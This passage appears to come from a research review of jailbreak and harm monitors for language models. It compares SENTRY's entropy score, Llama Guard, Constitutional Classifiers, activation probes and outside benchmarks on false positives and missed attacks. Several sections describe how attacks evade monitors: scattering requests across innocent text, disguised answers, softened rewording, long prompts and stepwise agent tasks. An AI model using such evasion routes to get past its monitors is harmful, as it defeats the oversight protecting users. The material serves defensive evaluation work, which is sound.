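Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on 16 transfers from one dataset to another where the model's error rate exceeded the target. Fixed thresholds failed to meet the target on 14, as did adaptive thresholds at all seven step sizes. But the adaptive rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after errors. Because the system answers only above the threshold, it would answer more after making mistakes. Unless the experiments used the opposite sign, the result is weak evidence against adaptive methods. A third approach,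 a monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including those it withheld, correctly certified none of the 16. It still released 65% to 97% of outputs on data where the target was attainable.

Both the monitor and conformal decision theory need quick feedback, which is easy to get when an answer has a checkable result but much harder to get for harm. The operator may never learn that a user followed a set of instructions, and a report that arrives a month later cannot correct the decisions made in between. If the feedback comes from a harm classifier, the limit applies only to what the classifier labels harmful, as in C-SafeGen. If it comes from users who report one harmful output in ten, a 1% limit on reported harm allows an actual rate of 10%.

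## Uncertainty scores against dedicated harm classifiers

A conformal method can hold any score to the same miss rate, so an uncertainty score and a harm classifier can be compared by how much acceptable content each blocks at that rate. Both filters should judge the same cases, with labels that record whether the content is harmful, not whether the model refused or whether the prompt came from a collection of attacks. Some of the harmless cases should resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a score can succeed by detecting a topic or an odd format. If the comparison is of how much harm each filter catches, the false positive rates should be equal, since any filter catches more harm if it flags more content. Both filters also need the same text, since a harm classifier cannot find harm in an answer that stops before the harmful part.

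Few published tests meet all these conditions. *TERM* (2026) compares six signals for detecting jailbreaks, including next-token entropy, with each threshold set to keep the false positive rate at or below 5% on its training data. But it counts every prompt from a jailbreak dataset as a positive case, even if the model answered safely. Chen and colleagues compared first-token confidence with three other jailbreak detectors, none of which was a dedicated harm classifier. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports results for an uncertainty score and a trained detector on the same prompts. A perplexity filter wrongly flagged 49.8% of the harmless prompts, while the trained detector wrongly flagged 1.9%. These results do not show how the two would compare at the same false positive rate.

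### SENTRY and Llama Guard

The most direct comparison comes from Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. Their system, SENTRY, looks for jailbreaks in four steps:

1. The answering model writes the first ten tokens of its answer, always choosing the most likely token.
2. A keyword search looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". If it finds one, the attack counts as unsuccessful.
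3. SENTRY takes the negative log-likelihood of each token and weights it by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is removed. The weights add up to 1.
4. SENTRY flags the prompt if the total is above a threshold, which is the level that three quarters of harmless prompts stay below.

Suppose three tokens have negative log-likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. Their plain average is 0.6. If the third token carries most of the meaning and has a weight of 0.8, and the others have 0.1 each, the weighted average is 1.23. Rubenbauer and colleagues call this weighted average an entropy, but it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

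The test of SENTRY used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 harmful ones wrapped in a jailbreak. It compared SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's harm classifier, and with the unweighted average negative log-likelihood. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for detecting successful attacks.

| Answering model | SENTRY | Llama Guard 3 1B | Unweighted average |
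|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

SENTRY did better than Llama Guard on six of the seven models and much worse on Vicuna, which has weaker safety training. The typical scores in the next table show why. Each is the average of the middle half of the scores in its group.

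| Answering model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Harmful with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Llama 3 8B refused every plainly harmful prompt, with so little uncertainty that these prompts scored slightly below the harmless ones. This fits the explanation suggested by Tomani and colleagues' results, that refusals score low because they are predictable. Low scores on harmful prompts do no damage if the model always refuses. But the keyword search found no refusal in Mistral's answers to 62% of the plainly harmful prompts, and those prompts also scored about the same as harmless ones. The search is unreliable for Mistral, which has no standard refusal phrase, so 62% may be too high. On Vicuna, the jailbreaks that got past its safety training scored lower than ordinary requests.

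The DeepSeek result may have little to do with harm. The lower and upper quartiles of its scores for jailbreak prompts were both 0.81, so at least half of those prompts had practically the same score. The most likely reason is that the model began its answers with the same words whatever the request.

### How the test favoured SENTRY

Llama Guard judges content, but it received only the first ten tokens of each answer. An answer cut off at "I'm happy to help. Here is the" contains nothing harmful. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard needs much more text, and they present SENTRY's ability to work with less as an advantage. An early decision is useful because it can stop an answer before the user sees any of it. But a harm classifier can decide even earlier by reading the prompt, so a fair test of early detection would compare SENTRY with a classifier that judges the full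 prompt.

The false positive rates also differed. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY's 72% precision and 100% recall mean that it caught all 50 attacks and raised about 19 false alarms on the other 100 prompts. Llama Guard's 86% precision and 50% recall mean that it caught 25 attacks and raised about 4 false alarms. Some of these false alarms may have been for plainly harmful prompts that the model refused, since those did not count as successful attacks. Llama Guard might have caught more attacks with a threshold that allowed 19 false alarms, but this was not tested.

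The tests also didn't include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers. The wrappers gave the model a persona and interfered with the text, which could make the first words of any answer less predictable. Without that control, nobody can tell whether SENTRY detected harmful compliance or just a strange prompt.

Rubenbauer and colleagues ran a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, based on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. SENTRY's F1 score for attacks on Llama 3 8B was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for Llama Guard. That resemblance makes this a better test, but as before, only the attacks had wrappers. Rubenbauer and colleagues also cite a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 1.0 on XSTest as evidence that SENTRY does not flag harmless requests. If "harmless" is the positive class in those figures, as seems likely, SENTRY wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless prompts.

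### When attacks are rare

SENTRY's threshold is set to flag a quarter of harmless prompts, so a false positive rate near 30% is unsurprising. A rate this high lowers the F1 score only modestly in a test where a third of the prompts are attacks, but it matters much more in a real service.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. If SENTRY catches all 100 and flags a quarter of the other 9,900, it raises 2,575 alarms, of which only about 4% are for attacks. With 10 attacks instead of 100, the share falls to 0.4%.

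Whether 4% is good enough depends on the losses assigned to each kind of error. With the earlier losses of 50 for a missed attack and 1 for a wrong block, blocking is worthwhile above about 2%. The table applies those losses to the rates measured on Llama 3 8B.

| Filter | Loss with 100 attacks | Loss with 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 500 |
| SENTRY | 2,475 | 2,498 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, ten tokens | 2,896 | 650 |

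SENTRY has the lowest loss when one prompt in a hundred is an attack, even though 96% of its alarms are false. Once attacks are rare, the loss depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. At one attack per thousand prompts, SENTRY produces five times the loss of having no filter, and Llama Guard on ten tokens is not worth using either.

SENTRY may flag more than a quarter of harmless prompts. Its threshold on Llama 3 8B was 0.21, based on 50 harmless prompts. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored another 2,000, the average of the middle half was 0.24, so the old threshold would probably flag more than half of them. At that rate, only about 2% of the alarms would be real even with 100 attacks, which is roughly the break-even point. The difference between the samples is large enough to change the decision, although they describe the smaller one as fairly generalisable. An operator could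 raise the threshold to 0.34, and three quarters of the 2,000 prompts would fall below it. But SENTRY would then miss at least a quarter of the attacks, because that many scored 0.33 or less.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a far lower false positive rate on a much narrower policy. Anthropic writes rules for what its models may and may not help with, uses a language model to generate examples from the rules, and trains classifiers on the examples. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making banned chemicals.

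*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's own service, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. The version that people had attacked for thousands of hours was an earlier prototype. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), states that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and that the improved version was similarly robust in synthetic tests.

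*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. The second-generation classifier therefore reads each answer together with its prompt. Later versions use a cascade to save computing power.

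Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
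|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, or 5 in 10,000. SENTRY's threshold would flag about 2,500 of every 10,000 harmless prompts. The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system refused, so refused harmless requests made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

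The drop in vulnerabilities is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the last system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would find 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found attacks on the third system that worked across the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

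These results do not show how SENTRY would compare, because nobody has run both systems on the same prompts. A policy limited to a few kinds of weapon is easier to enforce without false alarms than one that also covers harassment, fraud and self-harm. The figures also come from the company that built the system.

### An outside benchmark

In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis compared harm classifiers from several developers on the same 7,232 prompts. The prompts came from WildGuardTest, which includes synthetic examples; ToxicChat, which contains real messages to a chatbot; and XSTest. NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers, was a partner in the comparison, though Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

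Artificial Analysis found no single best classifier. Some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, and the right balance depends on which mistake is worse for a service. The main measure is the average F1 score over the three datasets. F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are, so the average partly obscures this trade-off. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones on every dataset. Its F1 score would be 0.92 on XSTest, where 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe, but 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. An operator should therefore look separately at recall and the false positive rate, which Artificial Analysis also reports.

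The benchmark covers only prompts, not answers, and includes no uncertainty scores. It also gives little information about new policies, because the testers gave each classifier that accepts a written policy one broad policy for all three datasets. They leave it to future benchmarks to test how well a classifier follows an operator's own policy.

### Where harm classifiers fail

A harm classifier does worst on content its training or policy did not cover. Hu compared four harm classifiers with six general-purpose language models on the same items. All four classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, with its narrow policy, missed even more.

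The best choice also depended on how common harmful content was. If misses and false alarms counted equally, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest weighted error of the general-purpose models when at most 10% of the content was harmful, despite its high miss rate. If misses counted ten times as much as false alarms, it had the lowest weighted error only when 1% of the content was harmful.

Language is another limit. Rubenbauer and colleagues note that most of Llama Guard's training data is in English and that newer versions cover up to eight languages. They consider SENTRY less tied to particular languages, but their version takes its weights from an English word-similarity model. For another language, an operator would have to replace that model and test the result.

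Harm classifiers are also weak when a task's purpose becomes clear only over several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026) breaks harmful tasks for computer-using AI agents into steps that look innocent individually. Given only the first step, no classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps, the best classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, flagged 27%. The test used descriptions of the tasks, so it does not show what the classifiers would detect while an agent was working.

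The most worrying failures are on requests that the answering model fulfils. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness without changing their intent. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 answered 12 of the most direct versions and 340 of the least direct. The harm classifiers flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct.

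Karne set every classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked at 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of them through, and the best classifier, the largest version of gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 through. After training on softened versions of both harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the harmful requests the model answered, up from 24%. Harm classifiers can evidently learn to recognise indirect requests, but someone has to notice which requests they miss and write training examples.

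A second signal could help with these failures, but they do not show that uncertainty would be a suitable one. A model may be as sure of its answer to a softly worded request as of its answer to an ordinary question, and Karne did not measure whether this happens.

### Activation probes and the cost argument

One argument for using uncertainty scores is that they require almost no extra computation, because the answering model computes token probabilities anyway. A separate harm classifier has to process all the text again, but a probe trained on the answering model's internal activations does not. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Their whole system, including the larger classifier for suspicious cases, adds roughly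 1% to total computation, according to Anthropic.

The probe in that system did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the recorded attacks succeeded against it, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. Jiao and colleagues report that their activation-based detector outperformed leading open harm classifiers while using 250 times fewer trained parameters, including on benchmarks absent from its training data.

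*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of probes for a deployed system. The Google DeepMind team trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The "selected probe" in the table scores short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest score, while the simple probe averages over the whole prompt.

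| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

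The selected probe performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes can be fragile. The simple probe, which was trained on short prompts, missed nearly every attack inside a long prompt. Even the selected probe missed over 40% of the disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

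To choose thresholds, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. This weighting follows from how rare attacks are. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a ten-to-one weighting is right when about one request in 500 is an attack.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. This method used the probe's uncertainty about whether a request was harmful, not the answering model's uncertainty about its answer.

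A probe may also depend on the answering model's own decision to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested activation-based detectors on 15 models. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, so a detector could not do better simply by flagging more prompts. Detectors that used the activations just before the answer caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. Part of that gain came from refusals in unusual words, which the keyword search used to identify refusals had counted as answers.

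Detectors that used the activations at the end of the user's request depended much less on the refusal decision but were less accurate on reworded prompts. In every model, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs ranked harm better than Latent Guard, the original detector of this type. A test of entropy should include a baseline this simple, because an entropy score that ranks harm worse than word counts do is hard to justify, even if it takes little compute.

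Probes require access to activations, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. Some services provide token probabilities, which these customers could use to compute an uncertainty score. They could also run a separate harm classifier on the text.

### Doing without examples of harm

The other argument for uncertainty scores is that they need no labelled examples of harm. SENTRY comes close to this, since it sets its threshold using only harmless prompts. But it assumes that attacks score higher than harmless requests, which was not true on Vicuna. An operator can check this assumption only with attacks that succeed against the model, as Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge in discussing Falcon3 7B, on which none of their jailbreaks worked.

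*TERM* shows how much this assumption matters. It used labelled training data to decide whether a high or a low value should raise an alarm for four of its six signals, including next-token entropy. The researchers fixed the direction of their own cumulative monitor in advance, and it caught almost no attacks in a test of early detection.

A harm classifier may not need many labels either. Karne built a version of Latent Guard from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It separated directly worded harmful requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, though this fell to 0.83 for indirect ones. Anthropic's method generates training examples from written rules. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input, so an operator can change the rules without collecting new examples. All of these methods start from some statement of what the policy forbids, which an entropy score cannot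 use.

Token probabilities can also provide a more direct signal than entropy. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of first tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 for one prompt, and the reverse for another. The entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, but the refusal probability is 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.1 for the second. The refusal probability takes no more compute than entropy, and a higher value means the model is more likely to refuse. Its weakness is that it is highest for prompts the model would refuse anyway.

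### Adding uncertainty to a harm classifier

Uncertainty scores might improve a harm classifier even if they are a poor replacement for one. No published study appears to have measured how much information the answering model's uncertainty adds to a good harm classifier's score. Rubenbauer and colleagues leave combinations of SENTRY with other methods to future work.

Studies that combine other signals give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from their probe and a separate classifier, and fewer attacks succeeded than against either alone. The combination helped because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. They chose the weights on the test data, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

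Karne found much less benefit from combining detectors on softly worded requests. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but its false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. With the combined false positive rate held at 1%, flagging a request when either detector flagged it never beat the best single detector, and averaging two scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs. Most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, probably because all the detectors relied on explicit wording.

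Karne's requests would be a good test for uncertainty because it is known which ones the classifiers missed and which ones the model answered. A researcher could compute the entropy of the model's answers to the 153 requests that gpt-oss-safeguard let through, and of its answers to a large set of harmless prompts with similar wording. The researcher could then combine entropy with the classifier's score, hold the false positive rate at 1%, and count how many of the 153 requests the combination catches. If entropy is about the same for both sets of answers, the count will be close to zero.
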